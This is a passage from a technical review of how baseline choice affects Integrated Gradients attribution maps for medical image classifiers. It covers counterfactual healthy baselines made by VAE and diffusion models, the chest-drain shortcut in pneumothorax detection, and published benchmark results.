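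Yang and colleagues draw baselines only from training images on which the model gives similar outputs, because they argue that a distant baseline distorts the scores. They give the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), the first input has three times the effect of the second, but IG with a zero baseline gives them scores of 2.5 and 3.5. A nearby baseline restores the ratio of 3 to 1. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16 network, their method scored 0.487 on a test that adds pixels back in order of importance, compared with 0.443 for EG and 0.425 for IG.

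Choosing a baseline image with a model output similar to the patient's is risky for diagnosis, because the images with outputs most similar to a fracture's are mostly other fractures. If the fracture is dark in both images, the dark pixels get little credit, and there is almost no difference between the two outputs to explain.

### Samples from the healthy or opposite class

Drawing baselines only from healthy images avoids that comparison, and in the example it gives the fracture the full 0.8. Typical values still have an effect, because a pneumothorax differs only slightly in brightness from a healthy lung. Ordinary differences between patients also still get scores. Generating a healthy version of the same patient's image to use as the baseline can reduce those differences.

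Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, used opposite-class baselines for tissue slides. They divided each slide into patches, turned each patch into a list of features with a pretrained network, and applied IG to the features rather than the pixels. To explain a slide with a tumour, they drew baseline patches from 30 slides without one. They rejected a feature list of zeros because it may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset mean because it leans towards the most common class. Random patches were unsuitable because some would come from the same class as the slide.

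They also changed the quantity to be explained. IG follows the output for one class, while Contrastive IG follows the squared distance between the model's logits on the blend and on the baseline. Contrastive IG keeps the difference factor, so a feature that matches the baseline still scores zero.

The test used to compare methods starts with patches from the opposite class, swaps in the slide's own patches in order of importance, and measures how soon the model gives the right label. On slides of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, Contrastive IG scored 0.950 and plain IG 0.891 with one classifier. With another, the scores were almost equal (0.965 and 0.962). On slides of one type of lung cancer, Contrastive IG scored 0.603 and plain IG 0.396.

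Plain IG and EG also used the opposite-class baseline, so these gains must come from the new quantity and are not evidence for the baseline. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, scored 0.893 with the first breast cancer classifier, practically the same as IG. The published comparison doesn't include IG with a zero or average baseline, so using the opposite class is supported only by argument, not by a measured benefit.

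### Intermediate images unlike anything in training

IG takes gradients at every blend between the baseline and the image, and many of these blends look unlike any image the network was trained on. Training fits the network's output to real images but places few constraints on its gradients elsewhere.

A variant of the fracture detector shows how much this can matter:

$$K(x) = F(x) + \max(0,\ 0.4 - x_1) - \max(0,\ 0.4 - x_3) .$$

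If the bone pixels in real images are never darker than 0.4, the two extra terms are always zero on those images, so $K$ and $F$ give identical outputs and testing on real images cannot distinguish them. The path from a black baseline, however, starts with bone pixels of 0. On the fractured bone, $F$ gets scores of (0.4, 0, 0.4), while $K$ gets (0, 0, 0.8), with all the credit going to the bone on one side. $K$ also outputs 0 on the black image, so it passes the near-zero check. With intact bone as the baseline, the path stays within realistic values and both detectors get (0, 0.8, 0).

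Kapishnikov and colleagues made the same point with random functions of two pixels. Each function peaked sharply at one combination of pixel values, where both pixels mattered equally, and took random lower values everywhere else. IG sometimes gave one of the two pixels a score of zero because of how the function behaved far from the peak. They suggest that in real networks such behavior could depend on something as arbitrary as the initial weights.

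*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* applies this objection to most of the baselines above. Black, blurred and noise images are far from real medical images. EG starts from real scans, but they show other people's anatomy, so halfway along the path the input is two chests on top of each other. How severe the problem is depends on how the network was trained. Blends with a black baseline are dimmed copies of the patient's image, and a network trained with random brightness changes has been trained on some images like these.

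### Can a different path help?

Several recent methods keep the baseline and change the route from it to the image. On any path $\gamma$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

Suppose the pixel has the same value $c$ at both ends of the path and can change in only one direction. If it can only rise, then $c = \gamma_i(0) \le \gamma_i(\alpha) \le \gamma_i(1) = c$ at every point, so its value is constant. If it can only fall, the inequalities reverse and the value is again constant. Its rate of change $\gamma_i'$ is then zero everywhere, and so is its score. This is why Guided IG still gives a black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is black.

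Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over many baselines, all taken from the straight line between the original baseline and the image. They prove that the result is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $G(\alpha)$ is the share of the sampled baselines that lie before point $\alpha$. The difference factor is unchanged, so a black pixel still scores zero with a black starting baseline. This is easy to see directly, since a pixel that is black at both ends is black in every sampled baseline too.

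The method is meant to reduce noise. With evenly spread baselines, it cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to one third, which reduces the typical size of the noise by a factor of about 1.7. But it also gives less weight to the early part of the path, which halves the score if the gradient is constant. In that case, the score stands out from the noise slightly less than before. The experiments used formulas with three variables and no images.

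A path that can brighten a pixel and then darken it again can give attribution to a black fracture. In the three-pixel example, such a path could start at black, brighten the middle pixel to 0.8, then brighten the two outer ones, and finally darken the middle pixel to 0. The detector's output stays at 0 until the last step, so the fracture gets the full 0.8. The endpoints are the same as before, but the path now passes through intact bone, which in effect becomes the baseline.

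Kim and colleagues' method, Spectral IG, can also move a pixel away from its starting value and back, although it wasn't designed to. It treats the difference between image and baseline as a grid of numbers and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. It adds the strongest patterns first, so broad structure appears before fine detail. For a 2 by 2 image with three pixels of 0.8 and one black pixel, the first pattern brightens the black pixel to about 0.36 and the second returns it to 0. If the gradient is the same on the way up and on the way down, the two contributions cancel and the score is still zero, so any nonzero score depends on how the gradient changes in between. A vertical black line running the full height of an image never brightens, because every pattern is zero in those columns.

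Other methods change the formula instead of the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier method, IDGI, that drops the difference factor. At each step along the path, IDGI divides the change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. With a black baseline, the fractured bone then gets (0.13, 0.53, 0.13). The detector $H$, which ignores the middle pixel, gets (0.4, 0, 0.4), so the two models now have different maps. IDGI still fails for the modified detector $G$, which treats all shades below 0.2 as equally dark, because $G$'s gradient for a black pixel is zero all along the path. IDGI also no longer suppresses attribution to the black air around the patient.

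Myana and colleagues' method makes the division more even, so the maps are much more stable under small changes to the image. With their usual setting, $F$ gets (0.24, 0.31, 0.24) and $H$ gets (0.27, 0.25, 0.27). The middle pixel therefore gets a substantial score even when the model doesn't use it. The colour of the baseline has little effect, as expected without a difference factor. Across two networks, constant baselines of other colours changed localisation scores by less than 10%. Gaussian noise reduced one network's overlap with the labelled objects by three quarters but had almost no effect on the other's.

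### A test on photographs

Kim and colleagues compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network. The blurred baseline was a blurred copy of each photograph.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The numbers are DiffID scores, which Yang and colleagues introduced. One test adds pixels to an empty image in order of their attribution scores and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. Another removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly confidence falls. DiffID is the first result minus the second, so a high value means the map ranks the pixels roughly by how much the model's output depends on them.

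Changing only the baseline nearly doubled plain IG's score. The choice of path mattered even more with a zero baseline, but with a blurred baseline the three methods scored within 0.03 of each other. The baseline can therefore matter a lot to IG, at least on photographs and by this measure. Kim and colleagues call their zero baseline black, but their code sets it to zero on the network's input scale, where zero may represent grey.

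In an earlier test on 1,000 photographs, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ranked pixels using several baselines and removed the highest-ranked ones. Uniform noise and EG outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the ranking of baselines depends partly on how the test removes pixels. Neither experiment reports separate results for dark objects, so a baseline could score well in both and still give a black fracture no attribution.

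## Can a healthy version of the same image serve as the baseline?

The baselines in the previous section are built without information about where the disease is, so they can match a diseased pixel by accident. Most also differ from the patient's image in places unrelated to the diagnosis. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues try to avoid both problems in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, first posted in August 2025 and revised since. They use a generative model, a network that produces new images similar to its training images, to redraw the patient's scan without the disease. They then run ordinary IG with this counterfactual image as the baseline.

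### Three conditions for a baseline

Geiger and colleagues call their criterion semantic missingness. A baseline $x'$ for a scan $x$ has to meet three conditions:

1. The model's output for the disease is close to neutral, $F(x') \approx 0$.
2. The baseline is a plausible medical image.
3. The distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, is small.

A black image may meet the first condition but fails the other two. An X-ray of another, healthy person can meet the first two but not the third. The definition sets no threshold for a "small" distance, but a healthy version of the same image can be much closer to the original than a black image is. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 200 form a black fracture line and the rest show bone at 0.8. The Euclidean distance from this image to the same image with intact bone is 11.3, and the distance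 to a black image is 79.2.

With the intact version as the baseline, the difference factor has a magnitude of 0.8 at every fracture pixel and 0 everywhere else, whereas a black baseline gives the reverse. The blends along the path show the same bone with a fainter fracture, which is closer to the training images than a dimmed X-ray or two overlapping patients.

However, the difference factor can only be as large as the contrast between diseased and healthy tissue. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the air is only 0.15 darker than the average healthy lung. This difference can still stand out because the two images are nearly identical elsewhere. But the generator also has to add the fine vessels that a healthy lung would show there, and the lung between those vessels is nearly as dark as the air. The resulting map may be patchy and follow vessels in places where the patient has none.

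The closest image with a neutral output is not always the healthy one. For the three-pixel detector $F$ and the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8), intact bone at 0.8 is 0.80 away. A uniform grey of 0.53, the full blur from the previous section, also has an output of 0 and is only 0.65 away. However, using it as the baseline attributes part of the output to the bone. Only the second condition can exclude it, and only if bone that dark is implausible. The choice of baseline therefore depends heavily on what the generator has learned about healthy images.

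### Changing a latent code until the classifier reports "healthy"

The first of the two generators is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and its decoder network turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate copies and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that similar codes produce similar images. A small change to the code can then alter many pixels in a coordinated way, for example by filling a dark area with lung texture.

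Geiger and colleagues use the VAE as follows:

1. The encoder converts the patient's scan into a code.
2. The decoder converts the code into an image, and the classifier under study gives that image a probability of being healthy.
3. The software calculates how each number in the code affects this probability and adjusts the code to raise it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the probability reaches 0.99, for at most 50 rounds.
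5. The last decoded image becomes the baseline.

If $D(z)$ is the image decoded from code $z$, the full version of their method looks for the code that minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{healthy}}\big(D(z)\big) + \lambda\, \lVert x - D(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The second term penalises images that differ from the patient's scan. They set $\lambda$ to zero in their experiments, reasoning that the search starts from a near-copy of the scan and stops early. Without a penalty for unnecessary changes, how close the image stays to the scan depends on where the search starts and when it stops.

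The stopping point also fits the definition only partly. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.99 for "healthy" leaves 0.01 for the disease, which is close to zero. But the logit for "healthy" is then 4.6 higher than the logit for the disease, which is far from neutral. IG scores computed on logits therefore account for the whole change from a confident "healthy" prediction to the diagnosis.

Compression also makes the baseline inexact. For the brain MRI scans and the manometry images, the code uses 512 numbers to represent 262,144 pixels. Even an unaltered code gives an imperfect copy, so healthy pixels differ slightly from the baseline. If the copy loses a thin line or a small vessel, that detail can receive attribution even if it is unrelated to the disease. For chest X-rays, the researchers arranged the code as a grid that preserves spatial layout because this gave better copies.

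### Adding noise and removing it again

The second generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes each image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ at many different strengths,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \varepsilon ,$$

and the network learns to predict the noise. The number $a_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises, so that less and less of the image remains. To draw a new image, the software usually starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

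To make a counterfactual baseline, the network starts with the patient's scan and adds only part of the noise. Geiger and colleagues go up to noise level 70 out of 100 for manometry and MRI, but only to level 20 for chest X-rays. Light noise keeps more of the patient's anatomy, but it may also leave enough of a wide air pocket for the network to rebuild it.

The software then steers the image towards the healthy class while removing the noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once without a label ($\varepsilon_{\varnothing}$) and once with the label "healthy" ($\varepsilon_{h}$). It can do both because training left out the label 10% of the time. The software exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

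$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\varepsilon_{h} - \varepsilon_{\varnothing}) .$$

The researchers set $s$ to 7 for X-rays and MRI and to 15 for manometry. If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.30 and 0.34, $s = 7$ gives 0.58. This technique is called classifier-free guidance because it doesn't use a classifier.

Diffusion models also tend to make small changes all over an image. To suppress these, the software gives each pixel a weight $m$ between 0 and 1, depending on how much the model changed its neighbourhood. If $\hat{x}$ is the generated image, the final baseline is

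$$x' = m\,\hat{x} + (1 - m)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x - x' = m\,(x - \hat{x}) .$$

This weighting can also weaken a real finding. On chest X-rays, the weight is proportional to the size of the change. If the model brightens an air pocket by 0.15 but changes another part of the X-ray by 0.60, the air pocket gets a weight of about 0.25 and its change shrinks to about 0.04. For manometry, every pixel whose neighbourhood changed by at least 40% of the maximum keeps its full change.

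Thin findings are a further problem because this diffusion model works on images of 128 by 128 pixels, while the scans are 512 by 512, so each model pixel covers a 4 by 4 block of the scan. If the software averages each block, a black vertical line one pixel wide in bone with a pixel value of 0.8 becomes a grey line with a value of 0.6. The experiments included pneumothorax but not fractures, so they don't show how well the method would remove a hairline crack.

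### What the two propositions guarantee

Geiger and colleagues support their proposal with two mathematical results. The first concerns a perfect counterfactual, $x^*$. Its output is neutral, it is identical to the patient's image outside a set of pixels $S$, and the change in output depends only on the pixels in $S$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = 0 \ \text{ for every pixel outside } S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x^*) .$$

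The first part holds because the healthy pixels match the baseline, and multiplying by that zero difference gives them zero attribution, just as a black baseline gives a black fracture zero attribution. The second part then follows from completeness.

The proposition follows almost directly from the definition. In it, $S$ also stands for both the diseased pixels and the pixels responsible for the prediction, which are the same only if the network relies on the disease alone. The proposition therefore can't show that a network uses the right evidence, because that is one of its assumptions.

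No generator is perfect, so the second proposition covers approximate baselines. For any baseline $b$,

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*) \big\rVert_2 \le \left(\frac{L}{2}\,\lVert x - x^* \rVert_2 + G\right) \lVert b - x^* \rVert_2 .$$

The left side is the error, the distance between the map from baseline $b$ and the ideal map. $G$ is the largest gradient at any single pixel along the paths, and $L$ limits how fast the gradients change from one image to another. If the same $L$ and $G$ hold for all candidate baselines, the term in brackets is the same for each, so the upper limit on the error is proportional to the baseline's distance from the perfect counterfactual.

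The two terms in brackets bound two sources of error. The path from $b$ passes through different images than the path from $x^*$, so the averaged gradients differ. Both paths end at the patient's image, so the gap between them shrinks steadily to zero and averages half its initial size, which gives the factor of $L/2$. The image-minus-baseline factors also differ, by $x^* - b$, and the gradients multiply this difference by at most $G$.

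But reducing the limit on the error doesn't necessarily reduce the error itself. The three-pixel detector is a counterexample, with intact bone as the perfect counterfactual. For these baselines, $L$ is 0 and $G$ is 1, so the limit equals the distance.

| Baseline | Distance from intact bone | Scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact bone (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0 |
| Fracture partly removed (0.8, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | (0, 0.6, 0) | 0.20 |
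| Fracture removed, bone uneven (1.0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.28 | (−0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.14 |

The partly repaired bone is closer to the ideal but gives a worse map. The distance formula treats all pixels alike, but an error in a pixel that the network weights heavily matters more than a larger error elsewhere. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at certain inputs, so no finite $L$ exists for paths that cross such a jump.

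Nobody can measure the distance to $x^*$ for a real patient, because there is no scan of the same patient at the same moment without the disease. There may also be no single correct $x^*$, since healthy vessels could run through a collapsed lung in many ways. Geiger and colleagues partly address this by averaging IG over 50 generated healthy versions, a form of EG. They also implanted artificial tumours in healthy brain scans, where the original scan is the perfect counterfactual.

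### Earlier methods with the same idea

Generated healthy baselines predate semantic missingness. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. It added a third network, the fixed classifier being explained, and trained the generator to produce images that this classifier gives the intended diagnosis.

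The generator takes two codes, $z_1$ for the anatomy and $z_2$ for the disease. During training, $z_2$ is zero for every healthy image and random for every diseased one, because a given body has one healthy appearance but many possible diseased ones. To explain a real scan, the software searches for the two codes that best reproduce both its pixels and its classifier output. Setting $z_2$ to zero then produces a healthy version with the same anatomy.

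For their attribution method, Latent Integrated Gradients, they increase the disease code gradually instead of blending pixels. If $g$ is the generator, the map is

$$\big[g(z_1, z_2) - g(z_1, 0)\big] \times \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(g(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The intermediate images should look like a disease developing. However, the real scan doesn't appear in this formula at all. Geiger and colleagues criticise the method for this, since a reader wants an explanation of the patient's scan and not of an imitation. Dravid and colleagues themselves show failed copies of an unusually zoomed-in X-ray and MRI scan, which lack many details of the originals.

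The formula also does not guarantee completeness. It multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change, which is correct only if the pixels change at a constant rate. Take a single pixel with $F(x) = x^2$ that goes from 0 to 1. If it changes at a constant rate, the average gradient is 1 and the score is 1, the full change in output. If it follows $x = \alpha^2$ instead, the average gradient is $\tfrac23$, so the score is too low by a third. Geiger and colleagues preserve completeness by keeping the straight pixel path and the real scan.

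Sobieski and Biecek (2024) extend the latent approach in *Global Counterfactual Directions*. They train a small network to imitate how a classifier responds to changes in a single image's latent code, then use it to find a direction that can also flip the classifier's decision on many other images. This method finds counterfactuals without access to the classifier's internals.

A separate line of work started with tables of patient data. *Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients* (Duell and Seisenberger, 2023) combined IG with counterfactuals. The method finds the most similar real record with the opposite prediction, moves towards it in a straight line and stops where the prediction flips (Duell, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Science*). In the fracture example with a threshold of 0.4, a path towards intact bone would stop when the middle pixel reached 0.4. The fracture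 would get a score of magnitude 0.4, half of what it gets against the fully healthy version.

This method needs no generative model, but it is hard to apply to scans because even the most similar real scan shows another person's anatomy. Geiger and colleagues add that Duell's group used the counterfactual without comparing it with other baselines. That comparison is the newer paper's main empirical addition.

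### A chest drain that the map can hide

IG always gives a score of zero to any pixel that the generator leaves unchanged, like the hospital marker in the earlier example. The generator therefore partly determines which pixels can receive credit before IG computes any gradients. This can hide a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

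Chest drains are a well-documented example. Doctors insert these tubes to let out the air of a pneumothorax, so many X-rays with that label show a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no drain, although 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet.

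The 2021 clinical study *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* found the same bias in 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. In some subgroups, the tubes left established algorithms completely unable to distinguish diseased from healthy patients. Marking the edge of the collapsed lung in the training images significantly reduced the bias.

The problem persists in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that a model trained on images and text gives X-rays without a pneumothorax a higher score for the disease if they show a drain. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) deliberately built training sets in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. On test images with only one of the two, a standard network had an AUC of 0.23, so it mostly ranked patients who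 had only a drain above patients who had only a pneumothorax. This result shows how completely a network can adopt the shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often networks do so. Geiger and colleagues also took their chest X-rays from SIIM-ACR, one of Kina and Petersen's two data sources.

Suppose a network's output is $0.5p + 0.4d$, where $p$ is 1 if the X-ray shows the air of a pneumothorax and $d$ is 1 if it shows a drain. On an X-ray with both, the output is 0.9. The map depends on what the generator removes:

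| Removed from the baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of the air | Score of the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drain only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the map omits the drain, just as it omitted the marker. A network that used only the drain would be easier to detect, because its map would be blank.

Strictly speaking, the baseline in the first row doesn't satisfy semantic missingness, because the output is still 0.4. The only baseline in the table with a neutral output also lacks the drain. But a patient whose lung has re-expanded could plausibly still have a drain, so when a network is flawed, the most natural "healthy" image may not be the one with a neutral output.

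The VAE search can't reach its target of 0.99 for "healthy" while this network still responds to the drain, which pushes the search to alter the drain. The diffusion model has no such target, but it may still remove the drain if it has learned that healthy patients seldom have one. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) saw this in *RadEdit* with a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. When they used it to remove a pneumothorax without restricting where it could make changes, it could also remove the drain.

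They wanted to test classifiers on images that showed a drain but no disease. Their real test set had only 16 of these, so they generated 628 more by editing images while protecting the drain with a mask. A classifier trained on data where drains and disease nearly always occurred together had an accuracy of 93.3% on the real test set but only 17.9% on the edited images. The accuracy of a second classifier, trained to outline both the air and the drains, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that poor editing explains little of the first classifier's drop.

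The protected images are good for exposing a shortcut through the classifier's output, but as IG baselines they would hide it in the attribution map. If the generator keeps a drain that the network uses, the difference factor is zero, so the drain scores zero whatever the gradient. Removing too much is therefore the safer mistake for attribution. A removed drain that the network ignores correctly scores zero because the gradient there is zero, although stray gradients in the changed areas can add noise to the map.

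Image editing methods are gaining tighter control over where changes occur. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, train a mask that combines the edited X-ray with the original so that unrelated content stays the same. A baseline made this way is closer to the patient's own X-ray, but IG must give a score of zero to any pixel that the mask fully restores to its original value.

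A second baseline could reveal a shortcut that the first one misses. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) presents a method for changing possible shortcuts, such as drains and pacemakers, instead of the disease. If the generated image keeps the pneumothorax but lacks the drain, as in the second row of the table, IG gives the drain its 0.4. However, someone has to suspect the drain before they can choose to remove it.

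### Is the method circular?

The VAE search uses the classifier to create a baseline for explaining that same classifier. If the classifier has learned to rely on the wrong feature, the search may change that feature and leave the disease in place. It may also lower the output without producing a healthy image. In the three-pixel example, following the gradient of $F$ directly in the pixels leads from the fractured bone to the uniform grey of 0.53, not to intact bone. The decoder has to prevent this by keeping the search among realistic images.

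The search also favours changes that the classifier is sensitive to, and IG then bases its attributions on the same sensitivity, so a neat map is weak evidence that the baseline was good. The medXGAN results show how closely a generator can adapt to its classifier, which identified the intended class in 99.2% of the generated MRI scans but classified only 85.2% of the real ones correctly. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that their images show the features the classifier has learned, including its errors. The images are therefore useful for finding out what a classifier relies on, but not for learning what the disease looks like.

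Geiger and colleagues reply that their diffusion model works without the classifier, which "rules out any potential circularity issues". This answers the narrow objection, because a flaw in the classifier can't influence the baseline. But the two networks can still share a bias if they learned from similar data. The disappearing drains in Pérez-García and colleagues' experiments show that a diffusion model can also link treatment with disease. Another drawback of working without the classifier is that nothing forces its output on the generated image to be neutral. Using both generators provides some protection, because a finding that appears with only one of them is suspect.

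### Computing cost

A black baseline needs no model, while this method requires training a generative model for each type of image. On a single graphics processor, Geiger and colleagues trained their chest X-ray diffusion model in about 41 hours and the VAE in about one. Generating one baseline then took at most about 2.5 seconds on average with either model. For 50 baselines of one manometry image, the diffusion model needed 32 seconds because it repeats the whole process for each baseline. The VAE needed about 2.5 seconds because it searches once and then decodes 50 slightly different codes.

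## What do experiments on medical images show?

Experiments only partly support the predicted failure of black baselines. Geiger and colleagues came closest to testing it directly in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, where they compared their counterfactual baselines with black, white and several others. Black did much better than white on bright brain tumours and slightly worse on pneumothorax, as expected from the arithmetic. But it did slightly better than white on manometry, where many findings consist of low values and black should have done worse. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on fractures.

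### Three datasets and three measures

Geiger and colleagues trained one classifier for each type of image. They resized all images to 512 by 512 pixels and scaled the values to run from 0 to 1, so their zero baseline is black for X-rays and MRI scans. They computed attribution maps for 80 manometry images, 263 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax and 277 brain MRI scans with a tumour. These were all test images that came with a mask, which outlines the diseased region. The tumours are mostly bright because they take up contrast agent.

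All three of their main measures describe mask overlap. PR-AUC measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it. Precision and recall are calculated at each point down the ranking, starting from the highest score. Precision is the share of the pixels so far that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask's pixels found so far. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

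The second measure, the false positive attribution rate, is the share of attribution that falls outside the mask, so lower is better. In the three-pixel example, if the mask covers only the fracture pixel, the rate is 100% for the black baseline, which gives scores of (0.4, 0, 0.4), and 0% for the intact-bone baseline, which gives (0, 0.8, 0).

The third measure is the mean squared error (MSE) between the map and the mask, which barely distinguishes the baselines. It ranged only from 0.0131 to 0.0159 on chest X-rays. A blank map has an MSE equal to the fraction of the image inside the mask, and most pixels in these maps score close to zero. The MSEs therefore suggest that the masks cover very roughly 1.5% of a chest X-ray, 3% of a brain scan and 5% of a manometry image.

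The table gives the PR-AUC first and then the share of attribution outside the mask. The standard errors are all 0.02 or less.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.19, 85% | 0.12, 92% | 0.39, 65% |
| White (all ones) | 0.15, 88% | 0.15, 90% | 0.21, 84% |
| Blurred copy | 0.12, 89% | 0.14, 87% | 0.21, 81% |
| Uniform noise | 0.09, 92% | 0.07, 94% | 0.21, 82% |
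| EG, training images | 0.22, 83% | 0.12, 92% | 0.35, 75% |
| EG, healthy images | 0.24, 82% | 0.12, 92% | 0.37, 74% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion model | 0.23, 75% | 0.15, 85% | 0.44, 60% |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.32, 72% | 0.13, 88% | 0.45, 61% |

### Does black fail on dark findings?

For brain tumours, the zero baseline's PR-AUC was 0.39 and the white baseline's was 0.21, a gap many times larger than the standard errors. This is what the difference factor predicts for a bright finding. The black air around the head may also contribute to the gap. A white baseline gives that air the largest difference factors in the image, so any stray gradient there adds attribution outside the mask. The zero baseline also did better than EG on these scans, and it seems to be a good choice for a bright finding on a dark background.

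For pneumothorax, the white baseline scored higher than the black one, as predicted (0.15 against 0.12). But the gap is probably only about twice its standard error, and Geiger and colleagues did not test it for significance. The air of a pneumothorax may often be dark grey rather than black, and a black baseline would then lower its attribution scores without reducing them to zero. A white baseline also has a disadvantage here, because it lets the black air beside the patient receive attribution.

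On the manometry data, a zero baseline did better than a white one (0.19 against 0.15), even though it should suppress the low values that indicate a missing contraction. One possible reason is that only some of the dataset's six classes involve absent or reduced pressure. If the finding in the others is high pressure, a zero baseline suits them. A white baseline may also do worse because large parts of a pressure map are low even in healthy people, and it gives all of them large difference factors. The paper doesn't break the scores down by class, so it's impossible to tell. The gap between the two scores is also about as uncertain as the one for pneumothorax.

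The black-white comparison gives a clear result only for the finding on which a black baseline should work. It shows that the baseline's colour can matter a great deal in medical images, but it is weak evidence that a black baseline fails on dark findings in particular.

The size and shape of the abnormalities may explain why the blurred baseline did relatively well on chest X-rays and poorly on brain scans. If a pneumothorax mask covers 1.5% of the image, that is about 3,900 pixels, or a strip 20 pixels wide and 200 long. With a blur of 20 pixels' standard deviation, only about 38% of the weight at the centre of such a strip comes from the strip itself, so the baseline there differs clearly from the air. A round tumour that covers 3% of the image is about 100 pixels across, and 96% of the weight at its centre comes from the tumour, so the baseline there hardly differs from the tumour.

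Geiger and colleagues also tested Guided IG, which changes the path but not the baseline. On all three datasets, its PR-AUC and share outside the mask match those of IG with the zero baseline to two decimal places. The earlier argument about paths doesn't imply so close a match, because it applies only to pixels that are black at both ends of the path.

### How much do counterfactual baselines help?

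Counterfactual baselines, for which a generative model removes the disease from the same scan, were the only ones that did well on all three datasets. For manometry and brain MRI, the best of them beat the best conventional baseline on every measure (p < 0.01). Compared with the zero baseline, they reduced attribution outside the mask by up to 15% for manometry and 8% for the other two datasets. These reductions are relative, so on chest X-rays the share of attribution outside the mask fell from 92% to 85%.

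The diffusion model's counterfactuals helped least with pneumothorax, the dark finding that matters most here. Compared with the best conventional baseline, they significantly improved only the share of attribution outside the mask. A plain white image did as well in PR-AUC. Even the best map put 85% of its attribution outside the mask.

On chest X-rays and brain scans, images of other healthy people were no better than black as baselines. On chest X-rays, the PR-AUC was 0.11 with the average healthy image, 0.07 with a single random one, and 0.12 with EG over 50 of them, the same as with black. On brain scans, the average healthy image gave 0.18, less than half the score with black. Healthy samples did give the fracture full credit in the three-pixel example, but that example had no ribs or heart whose position could differ between people.

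Results also depend on whether IG explains the real scan or a decoded copy. Geiger and colleagues adapted Latent Integrated Gradients, the medXGAN method, to their own VAE, so it explained a decoded copy of each scan. Its PR-AUC on brain scans was 0.15, compared with 0.45 for ordinary IG, which explained the real scan using a baseline from the same VAE. They acknowledge that a better generator might narrow this gap.

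#### Is the generator doing the work?

If a generator has already removed the disease, a sceptic might ask why anyone needs IG. One could simply subtract the healthy version from the scan and display the difference. Geiger and colleagues tried this as a control, and it usually did much worse:

| Map from the VAE's counterfactual | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.33, 87% | 0.03, 97% | 0.16, 89% |
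| IG with the counterfactual as baseline | 0.32, 72% | 0.13, 88% | 0.45, 61% |

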